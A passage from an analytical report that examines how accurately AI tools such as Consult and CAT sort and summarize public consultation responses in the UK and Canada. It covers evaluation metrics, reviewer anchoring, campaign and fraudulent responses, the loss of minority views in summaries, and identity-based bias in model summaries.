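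The evaluation does not explain this rise. Better themes may account for much of it, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept Consult's answers. The Incubator nevertheless takes the combined results as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass the usual agreement between people. Neither the 0.86 nor the 0.816 in the main evaluation has a human benchmark from its own phase. The low early scores are evidence against reviewers simply approving whatever they see, because the early reviewers made many changes.

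The UK Government reported that, in the water evaluation, Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to agree and the groups had only one. A tool that copied one group's answers would score 100% on this measure. Consult's F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, against 0.74 between the groups, are a fairer comparison.

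Consult did less well in an earlier and much smaller test. Two policy advisers each labeled 200 responses to three questions, apparently without seeing Consult's answers, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers, who matched each other 62% of the time. The two advisers had worked on the original consultation, so they may have shared some of their senior colleague's habits, and Consult was then running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Still, this test comes closest to answering what a department would want to know.

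### CAT with and without sight of the answer

The Department for Transport evaluated its own tool, CAT, both blind and in live pilots. In the blind evaluation, where people had not seen CAT's output, the F1 score for mapping was 0.75. In the pilots, social researchers corrected CAT's mapping of 720 responses to seven questions, and the score was 0.93.

Some of this gap probably comes from showing people the answer first, but the two evaluations also used different questions. Paid participants had answered most of the questions in the blind evaluation, while those in the live evaluation came from the driving-test consultation and the Kharkiv survey. CAT's blind scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.90, so the choice of questions alone could make a large difference.

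The department's notes describe two ways that people labeled responses to the three blind questions from the transport strategy. For one question, two researchers separately coded a sample of 50 responses. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the other two questions, to save time, one researcher coded all the responses and the other reviewed a tenth of them, and agreement was 0.99. The questions differed here too, but the results suggest that people agree more when one checks the other's finished work than when both code independently, even if the finished work is a colleague's.

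Kappa is useful because most themes are absent from most responses. If a list has 16 themes and a response raises two, someone who ticks nothing still gets 14 of the 16 decisions right, or 88%. The department's 93% raw agreement in the blind evaluation is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

An annex compares CAT's agreement with human coders to the coders' agreement with each other. On the eight questions where paid online workers had done the mapping, kappa between the workers ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. CAT's agreement with them was slightly higher on every question, by 0.02 to 0.05. The transport question was coded by two researchers at the department who had developed the list of themes together. Kappa was 0.77 between the two researchers and 0.60 between CAT and the researchers.

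CAT therefore seems to match trained online workers, but it fell short of professional researchers in the department's only blind comparison with them. The second result matters more to a department that wants to replace professional analysts, but it is based on only 50 responses to one question.

CAT's errors in the blind evaluation were mostly added themes. Its recall was 0.90 and its precision 0.71, so it assigned most of the themes that people had assigned and many that they had not. Some of these additions may have been correct. On the paid workers' questions, a theme counted only if at least two of three workers had assigned it, so a theme assigned by CAT and only one worker counted as an error. But researchers in the live pilots also found cases where CAT had "read too much between the lines" and assigned a related theme that the response did not support.

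### From scores to counts

A mapping with many errors can still produce accurate counts if the errors cancel out. One question in the Scottish evaluation, which had ten themes, shows that they don't always do so. These are four of the ten:

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers removed | Reviewers added | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 |
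| J | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Consult overcounted theme A by 27% and undercounted theme B by 16%. More than half of the removals on this question concerned theme A. Makinson and colleagues found similar concentrations on other questions and suggest that certain themes are "problematic" because Consult and the reviewers interpret them differently. Errors concentrated in a few themes are easier to find and correct, since rewording one description might remove most of them. If nobody checks, though, they make some arguments look more common than they are and others less common.

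Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more for policy than the exact numbers. On this question, no theme moved more than one place, but Consult ranked A first and the reviewers ranked B first. On two other questions, a theme moved five places.

The rankings were steadier in the disability benefits evaluation. Themes moved half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places. This check left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. The Incubator set that cut-off because a handful of responses can move a rare theme several places. But the single reviewers checked about 4,200 responses per question, so a theme that 200 people raised would have been left out. The check shows that Consult ranks the common themes about right, but it cannot show whether Consult loses rare views.

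In the Scottish table, Consult found only five of the ten mentions of theme J. But it found 11 of the 12 mentions of another rare theme, so the theme J result is not evidence that it generally misses rare themes. Rare themes need a separate test with enough examples of each to measure recall.

CAT presents its counts with confidence intervals, which could give officials too much confidence because the intervals don't account for mistakes in assigning responses to themes. The program draws 1,000 random samples from the responses it has mapped, recalculates each theme's share, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the share might vary if a different but comparable set of people had responded. For a theme assigned to 20% of 25,600 responses, the interval would extend about half a percentage point either way, even if 1,000 of those assignments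 were wrong.

The department had first hoped to use the probability the model gave each answer as a measure of its confidence. This did not work because the probabilities appeared to be close to 100% for every decision, including those that human reviewers thought were wrong. The department's internal guidance recommends writing "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt", which is sensible for counts made by people too.

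### Compared with what human teams do

Human analysis of consultations isn't a very high standard to beat. The evaluations found that two people working from the same list often assign different themes to the same response. People also make clerical mistakes. In DSIT's early test, the two advisers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or departed from the method in 29 of 1,200 cases (about 2.5%). Consult made no errors of this kind. People also get tired and read later responses less closely than earlier ones.

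For very large consultations, departments sometimes have people analyze only a sample. Consult and CAT cheaply process every response. Sorting the responses to the water review cost £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Officials who discover a missing theme late could therefore afford to add it and map every response again, which few departments would pay a human team to do.

Reading everything does not by itself make the counts more accurate. If people carefully code 1,000 randomly chosen responses, their estimate for a theme raised by a fifth of respondents will usually fall within about 2.5 percentage points of the figure they would get by coding all of them. A model that overcounts the theme by a quarter will report 25%, no matter how many responses it reads. A team's mistakes also tend to differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas a single model may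 apply the same misunderstanding to the whole consultation. (People trained on the same ambiguous theme can share a misunderstanding as well.)

Processing every response has a clearer advantage over sampling when a point is rare, because a sample can easily miss it. This is a good reason to use these tools, but the published evaluations give little evidence of how often the tools find every response that makes a rare point.

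### Accuracy for different groups

An overall score can hide poor results for some respondents. A model may do worse on slang, unusual spelling or English written as a second language, and some groups write in these ways more often than others. The Department for Transport cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues, who found that models' errors in coding interviews were related to the speaker's characteristics, though the pattern varied across models and topics.

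In the disability benefits evaluation, reviewers changed Consult's themes for 27.0% of responses from people who reported a health condition or disability, and for 27.6% of responses from people who did not. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815. The sample was large enough to show a gap of a few percentage points, so Consult probably wasn't less accurate for disabled people as a whole.

The check could not show whether the model handled some disabled people's responses worse than others'. Over 21,000 respondents to the consultation reported a condition or disability, according to FE News' *DWP Publishes Response to Pathways to Work Consultation*. A single yes/no question puts someone with a learning disability in the same group as someone with back pain. If the model misreads responses from people with learning disabilities, thousands of easier responses in the same group could hide those errors.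 The reviewers also saw Consult's answer before giving their own, so any misreading they accepted would not have counted as an error.

CAT's check avoided this last problem by using the blind labels. The department compared F1 scores across 3,612 responses by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. Together these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in scores. Scores for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity were about 0.03 higher than for white respondents, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one people usually worry about.

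The weakness here was the sample, because the respondents were paid participants from an online research platform, which probably excluded people who find written English or computers very difficult. Only 7 respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyze. For the 129 people whose main language was not English, the average score was 0.01 lower, with a standard error of 0.02, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 lower to 0.03 higher.

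Both checks compared average accuracy, which can be the same for two groups even when the model's errors affect them very differently. The model might make a few errors on every theme for one group but repeatedly miss the same argument from the other, perhaps one that only the second group makes. Comparing recall on each theme within each group would reveal this difference, if enough people in the group had raised the theme.

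### Campaign responses

Before counting themes, officials have to decide which responses to count together. This decision can matter more than the accuracy of the theme assignments. Of the 50,114 responses to the water review, 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns by environmental and activist groups.

The Independent Water Commission merged campaign answers into its main results wherever the campaign's survey asked the same question. It reported answers separately where the wording or format differed, and did the same for two campaigns whose responses did not follow its questionnaire. The rule is reasonable and the Commission explained it openly, but it means that percentages in the same report can describe very different groups. The main result for the question about which outcome matters most comes from 1,616 people, because the campaigns had worded that question differently. On questions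 where the wording matched, campaign supporters could outnumber everyone else many times over.

Most of the responses on disability benefits also came through other organizations. Benefits and Work's *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics* reports that 14,763 of the 47,983 people who replied answered DWP's own questions, while 33,200 used surveys from three other organizations. Critics had complained that the official questions left out some of the most important proposals, including a stricter points rule for PIP. The campaign surveys let people comment on what DWP had not asked about. DWP's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* discusses these surveys in a separate chapter. An official who read only the themes from the main questionnaire could miss much of the public's reaction to the PIP rule, even if Consult had assigned every answer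 to the right theme.

Mapping errors can also multiply when a campaign supplies a template. If a thousand people send the same text and the model maps it incorrectly, the error may enter the count a thousand times. Officials can avoid this by grouping identical responses, checking the template's themes once, and having the model map only what individuals have added.

Processing every response also means processing the fake ones, unless someone removes them first. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) describes a University of Edinburgh study of the UK government's 2023 consultation on vaping. The health department had identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of the bots' answers were to multiple-choice questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. After the department excluded the fraudulent responses, about 80% of the rest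 supported the plans.

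## How written summaries leave out or merge views

Once a department has counted how many people raised each theme, someone summarizes the results in prose for ministers and the public. A table can include a theme that only ten people raised. A page of prose has room for perhaps twenty points, so the writer has to drop the rest or merge several into one sentence. Civil servants face the same limit when they write the page themselves.

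### Why a short text favors common views

The simplest reason summaries leave out or merge views is that they have to be short. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a proposal, of whom 900 write about cost and the other 100 make 20 different arguments, with five people behind each. A second sentence about cost brings the summary closer to what 900 people wrote, while a sentence about one of the rare arguments does this for only five. A writer who wants the summary to resemble the average response will therefore never get to the rare arguments. If the writer tries to include everybody instead, the result may be a phrase like "others raised practical concerns", which technically covers all 20 arguments but is too vague for readers to identify any of them.

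Repetition also makes models more likely to leave out rare arguments. Across the responses, a common argument appears hundreds of times in slightly different words, while a rare one appears a few times at most. In most texts that people summarize, such as news stories, the most repeated point is the main one, so models have probably learned to treat repetition as a sign of importance. But the most useful fact in a consultation may appear only once.

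A response's wording also affects how easily it can be summarized. "This will cost jobs" can go into a summary almost unchanged, but an unusual argument may need two sentences of explanation before a reader can follow it. Hesitant responses are even harder to summarize. If someone writes "I might support this if the buses still ran, but I honestly don't know", a model can easily miss the condition and the doubt and count them as a supporter, or leave them out altogether.

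### Testing 18 models on minority opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests these expectations. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs, refugees and internet influencers. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their own perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same question. The opinions and ratings form a dataset called DeliberationBank.

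The researchers wanted to score far more summaries than people could read, so they used the ratings to train an automatic judge, DeliberationJudge. It is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and outputs a score from 0 to 1 on each of the four points. They used it to score summaries by 18 models against every opinion being summarized.

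The models' overall scores were close, ranging from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. To see how minorities fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed the respondent's life. They identified minorities in two ways.

Respondents first said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. On tariffs, the summaries were less representative of those who said yes than of everyone else, by up to 0.08 depending on the model. On AI, the gap was about 0.02.

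The other method was statistical. Software converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers then calculated a local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an opinion with how crowded it is around that opinion's 20 nearest neighbors:

LOF = average density around the neighbors / density around the opinion

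A value well above 1 means the opinion is isolated. For the question on tariffs, the researchers calculated this value separately for people who expected good effects, people who expected bad ones and people who were neutral. This picked out people with unusual reasons, whichever side they were on. One person wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Someone answering the other question described using AI to ferment kombucha.

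The most isolated tenth of opinions scored an average of 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. They repeated the statistical test on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036. The gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so a department could not have avoided the problem by choosing a different model.

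These gaps are easier to interpret on the five-point scale that people used, where one point equals 0.125 on the judge's scale. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a point, and 0.036 is a little under a third of a point. The disadvantage is consistent, but gaps of this size don't suggest that the opinions are generally left out. A few may still be missing altogether, because an average can hide them when others come through well.

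The two methods mostly found different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Those who felt they were in a minority often held fairly common views and expressed them with uncertainty, for example by saying that they would need more data to judge the tariffs. The researchers suggest that models overlook such people because they write with less confidence or clarity. They give examples but did not test this, and Mahajan's audit of two Canadian government summaries points slightly the other way. Responses with more words such as "perhaps" and "I think" matched the summaries slightly better, other things being equal. Assertive language improved the match more, and brevity worsened it most. It's therefore uncertain whether hesitation itself makes models overlook people.

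### How far to trust the judge

General-purpose models were poor substitutes for human raters. Given the same instructions as people, their ratings had a correlation with the human ones that stayed below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a direct comparison, DeliberationJudge reached about 0.48 and the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 0.20. Some of DeliberationJudge's lead came from its training on human ratings. After seeing five rated examples, GPT-5 reached 0.37 when rating how well a summary represents an opinion, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge. All of these general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

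A correlation of 0.48 is still moderate. The human ratings may account for part of the shortfall, because only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary. The study therefore cannot show how closely two people with the same opinion would agree, and no judge can be expected to match human ratings much more closely than that. Random errors also matter less when the researchers average thousands of scores.

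The minority result may be partly due to an error in DeliberationJudge that always goes in one direction and so would not average out. The judge works badly on unfamiliar material. On two questions outside its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation with human ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. Unusual opinions on familiar questions are also unfamiliar to the judge, since it saw few of them in training. If it gives low scores to whatever it doesn't recognize, some of the 0.036 gap comes from the judge and not from the summaries. The random groups don't rule this out, because their opinions were as familiar as everyone else's. Ratings from people with unusual opinions would be better evidence. DeliberationBank probably contains enough of them for a check, but the study does not report one.

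The researchers asked the models for "an overall summary of the comments" and for percentages instead of absolute numbers, but not for rare arguments or minority positions. The gap therefore reflects what models do by default, and it might be smaller if a department asked for minority views. CAT makes this kind of request when it extracts golden insights.

### The audit of Canada's consultation

Mahajan examined published government summaries from the AI strategy consultation run by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). After removing French, very short, duplicate and off-topic texts, Mahajan had responses from 2,496 people on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. The official report covers each subject in six sentences.

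The audit converts every response and every summary sentence into an embedding. It then compares them using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts are very similar in meaning. A person's coverage is the similarity between their response and whichever summary sentence comes closest to it:

c(i) = max over j of cos(e_i, s_j)

Here e_i is the embedding of person i's response and s_j is the embedding of sentence j. A person counts as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average:

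c(i) < c̄ − σ

where c̄ is the mean coverage of all respondents and σ is the standard deviation. For education, the mean was 0.51 and the cutoff 0.39.

To get a baseline for the means, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Over 2,000 draws, the random summaries averaged 0.565 for education, and the official summary scored 0.514, or 9.1% lower. For trust, the random summaries averaged 0.579 and the official summary scored 0.533, or 8.0% lower.

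Mahajan also sorted the responses into groups by meaning, nine for education and seven for trust. The share of excluded people differed enormously between them. These are eight of the sixteen groups:

| Subject | Group | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
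| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries manufacture a consensus by filtering out dissent. Parts of the audit support this better than others.

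### What the exclusion rates show

Readers can learn almost nothing about the summaries from the headline totals of 16.9% excluded for education and 15.3% for trust. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. A superb summary and a terrible one would both exclude roughly that share of people, because the cutoff moves with the average. The education results also follow a bell curve closely at other cutoffs. The audit excludes 31.8% of respondents at half a standard deviation, where a bell curve would give about 31%, and 1.6% at two standard deviations, where it would give about 2%.

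The differences between groups are more informative, because every group would have a rate of around 16% if exclusion had nothing to do with what people wrote. Rates of 79% and 88% mean that the people with the lowest coverage are concentrated in a few groups, several of which are hostile to AI. Two other embedding models ranked the same groups as the worst covered.

Two sceptical groups had few excluded members, however. Only 0.7% of the group labeled as sceptical of AI in education fell below the cutoff. The second group was 415 people who doubted that AI can be trustworthy, and subtracting the other groups' published figures from the total leaves at most about ten of them excluded. Meanwhile, half of the people in the group on trust through transparency and regulation counted as excluded, even though the summary opens by stating that trust in AI depends on "transparency, accountability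 and robust governance".

One possible explanation is that the measure responds to how people write as well as what they think. The shortest fifth of responses had coverage about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones. A five-word answer gives the embedding little to match, even if the summary contains the same idea. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both subjects, 154 were excluded on both, nearly three times as many as expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as a sign that AI summaries miss some people because of their writing style. But someone who rejects AI will probably reject it on both subjects, so a consistent opinion would produce the same result.

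The names of the groups should also be treated with some caution, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them after reading the ten most typical responses in each. The audit compares each response only with the six sentences in the government's report on the same subject, so it can count a person as excluded even if their objection appears elsewhere in the report. Other parts of the report mention fears of an AI bubble, environmental damage and harm to creative workers.

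The audit shows that the summaries are far from the responses of certain groups, most of them critical of AI. Finding out whether the summaries omitted those groups' arguments would require reading the lowest-scoring responses. Mahajan describes low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. A summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement" gets a middling score, which cannot show whether the change was fair.

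### Why random responses can beat a summary

Responses from six randomly chosen people apparently represented the public better than the government's summary did, but they had advantages of style that have little to do with representation. Members of the public were answering the same questions, often in the first person and with words borrowed from the questions, whereas the summary is written like a policy document. Embeddings capture style as well as meaning, so responses can resemble one another simply because they are written in a similar way.

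The random responses could also be longer than the report's sentences. Mahajan joined each person's answers to as many as three questions into one text, then compared six of these texts with six single sentences from the report. A person who wrote a paragraph on each question could cover more subjects than any one of those sentences.

A simple test would be to rewrite the official summary in the public's style and measure it again. Mahajan's methods include a check of this type, but the paper reports no result from it, so it is unclear how much of the 8% to 9% shortfall would remain.

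The shortfall may also be less unusual than it looks. Across random draws, coverage had a standard deviation of 0.024 for education and 0.022 for trust. Both official summaries were about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw. If the draws followed a bell curve, around one in fifty would have had coverage that low. Mahajan reports a probability below one in a thousand, which is difficult to reconcile with those figures.

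On a second measure, the Wasserstein-2 distance, the trust summary was within the ordinary range for random draws. This measure treats the responses and the summary sentences as two sets of points and calculates the least movement needed to turn one into the other. The distance for trust was 0.684. Random draws averaged 0.665 with a standard deviation of 0.024, so many would have been further away than the summary. The education summary did somewhat worse, at 0.706 against 0.671.

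Mahajan's comparison of key phrases does not show bad faith, because it does not measure whether the missing phrases came disproportionately from one side. About 77% of the key phrases in the education summary also appeared in the responses, but only 13% of the phrases in the responses appeared in the summary. For trust, the figures were 83% and 18%. Mahajan calls this "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any honest short summary of a large body of text will show the same imbalance. The education responses contained 2,272 different key phrases and the summary contained 30, so most of the public's phrases had to be left out.

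### Softer wording and false agreement

A summary can include a view but weaken it. Mahajan had GPT-4o-mini compare 20 matched concepts from each of the two subjects with the responses they came from. It classified 15 concepts from each subject as preserved. Of the other ten, it classified nine as weaker and one as more abstract, mostly where people had written about urgency, risk or opposition. It also judged four of the six education sentences to be more neutral than the responses closest to them.

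Another sentence, which supposedly reversed the public's position, looks more like a softening of it. The report states that respondents emphasized critical thinking and ethics "over narrow technical training", whereas the closest responses called for the humanities to replace training focused on AI. Both versions put the humanities first, but a minister who expanded AI courses and added some ethics to them would be acting consistently with the report's sentence and not with the responses.

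These are small numbers, and a language model made the judgments. Mahajan ran the model five times and checked that its answers agreed, but consistent answers can still be wrong. On trust, the runs disagreed too much about the direction of the sentences for Mahajan to use the result.

The summary may also contain insertions. The model found no close match in the responses for the sentence "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities", and Mahajan calls such sentences editorial additions. But the government had asked how to ensure equitable access to AI literacy, and a group of 55 people wrote about libraries, so the sentence could easily be a general version of what they wrote. Its phrasing is still odd because it presents the point as fact, without attribution.

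Summaries can also present what some people think as what everyone thinks. The official report, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), begins its education section by saying that respondents "had a clear view" that Canada needs both broad digital literacy and advanced AI expertise. About 35% of the education responses in Mahajan's audit belonged to groups labeled as sceptical, critical or opposed to AI. Some of those people may also want more digital literacy, but the phrase "clear view" doesn't show that respondents were divided over AI.

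This gets worse as the text gets shorter. The report has a section on each subject and then a conclusion that condenses the sections. A web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, condenses the findings again into a few bullet points. Scepticism fades at each step:

| Subject | Section of the report | Conclusion of the report | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "Many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" | "General consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance | Require transparency and oversight; address key risks |
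| Growing AI companies | "Skepticism runs deep", and many warn of an AI bubble | "Opinion was clear" that companies need support, mentorship and capital | Choose sustainable growth over "hype-driven scaling" |

A proofreader checking for factual errors would not catch any of these changes. Someone who read only the web page would learn that Canadians want AI done carefully, but not that many of them doubted it should be done at all.

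Several Canadian academics noticed the same thing without using software. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that calls for strict regulation and penalties appear throughout the body of the report, while the conclusion reports agreement on certification, audits and literacy programs. On their own, these amount largely to self-regulation, and Scassa calls this a "rather convenient consensus" given where the government was probably heading. The conclusion does mention strict liability laws, under security. Attard-Frost objects in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the report lists conflicting recommendations, such as robust regulation and faster adoption, but not how many people supported each.

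The experts' advice seems to have been treated similarly. ISED also used its AI system to summarize 32 reports from a task force it had appointed. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, gave the same reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared the results with the government's summary. The government's version consistently softened passages where experts had set out policy choices and their consequences. Comparing AI summaries with each other cannot show which is most faithful to the reports. But the softening was avoidable, because other models given the same documents kept more of the choices.

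Models can make the public sound happier as well as calmer. On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, AI-generated summaries of users' posts over-represent positive emotions. The AI selects posts that are more positive than users' posts overall, then writes a summary that is more positive than the posts it selected. An official who checked the summary only against the selected posts would catch the bias in the writing but miss the bias in the selection.

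### What the Canadian government says it did

According to ISED, a survey tool first analyzed keywords, topics and sentiment. Four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) then identified themes in the submissions and classified the responses. Staff reviewed the results, and ISED consulted outside researchers on the method, including how to look for "meaningful minority opinions". ISED describes the outcome as "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

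ISED drafted the report partly from the system's output, with some passages "paraphrased or taken directly", but does not identify those passages. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what caused the softening. A model may have dropped the hostile responses, or an official may have toned down a blunt summary. Mahajan attributes the gaps to a structural property of AI summarization, but the audit covered only the finished text and included no human-written summary of the same responses for comparison. Scassa notes that people put a spin on things all the time, and that describing a technical process can make the result seem more objective than it is.

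ISED gives one accuracy figure, a success rate of at least 90% in assigning responses to categories. It gives none for the six sentences that followed. Najera and colleagues warn about cases like this, where an accuracy score makes an analysis look valid although no one has checked whether it represents the public.

Journalists at BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers by searching the submissions for lists of keywords. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that words related to economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words related to harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts are crude, because "ethical" can appear in praise as well as in a complaint, but these counts are better evidence for the consultation report's statement that people were divided than for the "general consensus" in its conclusion.

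BetaKit asked the minister's office how the AI classification had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data but did not address the weighting. ISED does not seem to have replied publicly to Mahajan's audit. Its report includes a general caveat that the conclusions are summaries and do not give "a granular view" of the consultation. ISED deserves credit for publishing the anonymized responses and the expert reports, since Mahajan, Geist and BetaKit could not have checked its work without them.

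### When the submissions themselves grow alike

A summary can also lack variety because the submissions themselves lack it. More people now use language models to help them write to governments, and the models can remove distinctive details before any official sees the text.

The best evidence comes from petitions. In 2023 the website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used the delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). They collected 1.5 million petitions and compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks.

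Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. The median petition grew from 110 words to about 164 and became harder to read by one and a half school grades. In titles, where short verbs such as "stop" and "let" had been the most common, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. Independent raters found petitions from users with access to the tool better written and more persuasive, but those petitions did not attract more signatures or comments.

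The 23% is the effect of having the tool available. The researchers estimate that somewhat more than half of the petitions in those weeks were AI-generated, so the effect on petitions written with the tool was probably larger. But the measure, embedding similarity, cannot distinguish a loss of ideas from a loss of individual style. Everyone who used the Change.org tool also had the same model and hidden instructions. People who respond to a consultation use a variety of models and prompts, so their texts may converge less.

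In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compared comments by language models with comments by people in government consultations. They assembled 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules, gave models proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched a point real commenters had raised. The models criticized proposals broadly but in general terms, with fewer citations, less detail and less personal experience than people did. Instructing a model to write as a particular type of person did not solve the problem.

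The models in this test had no person's story or knowledge to work from, so the test shows what a model contributes when the person contributes little. A bus company that supplies its timetable and asks for help with the wording should get a much more specific comment. Such details are worth keeping because they sometimes end up in the law. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies directly used wording from 26% of the comments matched to provisions added to the final rule, and from 11% of those matched to provisions that were modified.

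Writing with AI also benefits the individual. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the comments written with it received higher quality ratings. It did not improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended mainly on their education.

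This leaves respondents with a conflict between their own interest and the quality of the whole consultation. In Mahajan's audit, longer and more assertive responses matched the official summaries better. A language model can easily produce such responses, so each person who uses one may improve their own chances of being represented. But if thousands of people do the same, the common arguments will reach the summarizing model in even more uniform language, and the unusual ones may lose the details that made them useful. The volunteer firefighter who asks a chatbot to "write a response about the speed limit" may send the ministry a polished page on emergency services that leaves out driving to the station in a private car.

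## Whether summaries treat all speakers equally

A summary can mention every argument and still be tilted if it treats the people who made them unequally. A model may report one person's point in full and reduce another's to a vague half-sentence because of their jobs, the language they used or the order in which their texts appeared.

### One comment under 32 identities

Kim and colleagues tested this by keeping the text the same and changing the stated author. They took 182 comments from two US rulemakings, 102 on the Department of the Interior's rules for environmental reviews and 80 on a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to repeal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. They removed whatever identified the writer, then added a signature and an opening line with an invented name and job. The 16 names suggested a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. They paired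 each name with two jobs, street vendor and financial analyst, to make 32 identities. One further version had no name or job.

The two jobs differ greatly in prestige, and neither has an obvious connection to environmental rules. The researchers avoided doctors and lawyers because their expertise might be a good reason to take a comment more seriously. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then summarized every version. The main prompt was simply an instruction to summarize the comment. Including repeat runs, other prompts and versions with deliberate spelling mistakes, this produced over 106,000 summaries.

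For each summary, the researchers calculated how much the added identity changed its embedding similarity to the comment:

Δ = similarity(summary with identity, comment) − similarity(summary without identity, comment)

A negative Δ means that adding the name and job moved the summary away from what the person wrote. They made the same calculation for sentiment, reading level and length, then compared the results for the two jobs.

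| Measure | Average summary | Change when the analyst becomes a street vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | 0.77 | −0.010 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.25 | +0.028 |
| Reading level, in US school grades | 18.3 | −0.71 |
| Length, as a share of the comment | 55% | −0.3 percentage points |

Kim and colleagues describe the first two changes as about 1% and 3%. The drop in similarity is the most solid result, because it appeared in all eight models, in both rulemakings and under two other prompts. The evidence for a shift in sentiment is weaker. The shift disappeared when the prompt asked for one paragraph with three key points, and repeated runs of the same comment were less consistent on sentiment than on the other measures. The evidence on length was inconclusive.

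The summaries of the vendor's comments were still at grade 16, the end of a four-year university degree, and harder to read than most official documents, so the change in reading level is less serious than it sounds. The researchers had planned to treat a higher reading level as the worse outcome, but after seeing the results, they decided that a change in either direction counts as unequal treatment.

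### How much the job title itself explains

The inserted words may account for part of these differences. Both street vendor summaries that Kim and colleagues print mention the job, and one introduces the writer as "an Evangelical Christian and street vendor". The original comment did not mention a job, so including one makes the summary less similar to the original. "Street vendor" is also probably further from the usual vocabulary of environmental regulation than "financial analyst".

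For reading level, it is possible to estimate the size of this effect. The researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

"Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three. If two 100-word summaries each name the job once and are otherwise identical, the three extra syllables raise the grade level by 11.8 × 3/100, or about 0.35 grades, which is half of the measured gap. In 50-word summaries, they would raise it by 0.71 grades, which is the whole gap.

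Similarity is harder to break down, but most of the change seems to come from adding any identity. Averaged over the eight models, adding a name and either job lowered similarity by about 0.037, more than three times the difference in similarity between the two jobs. Similarity fell by 0.080 with Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose very slightly with both Claude models.

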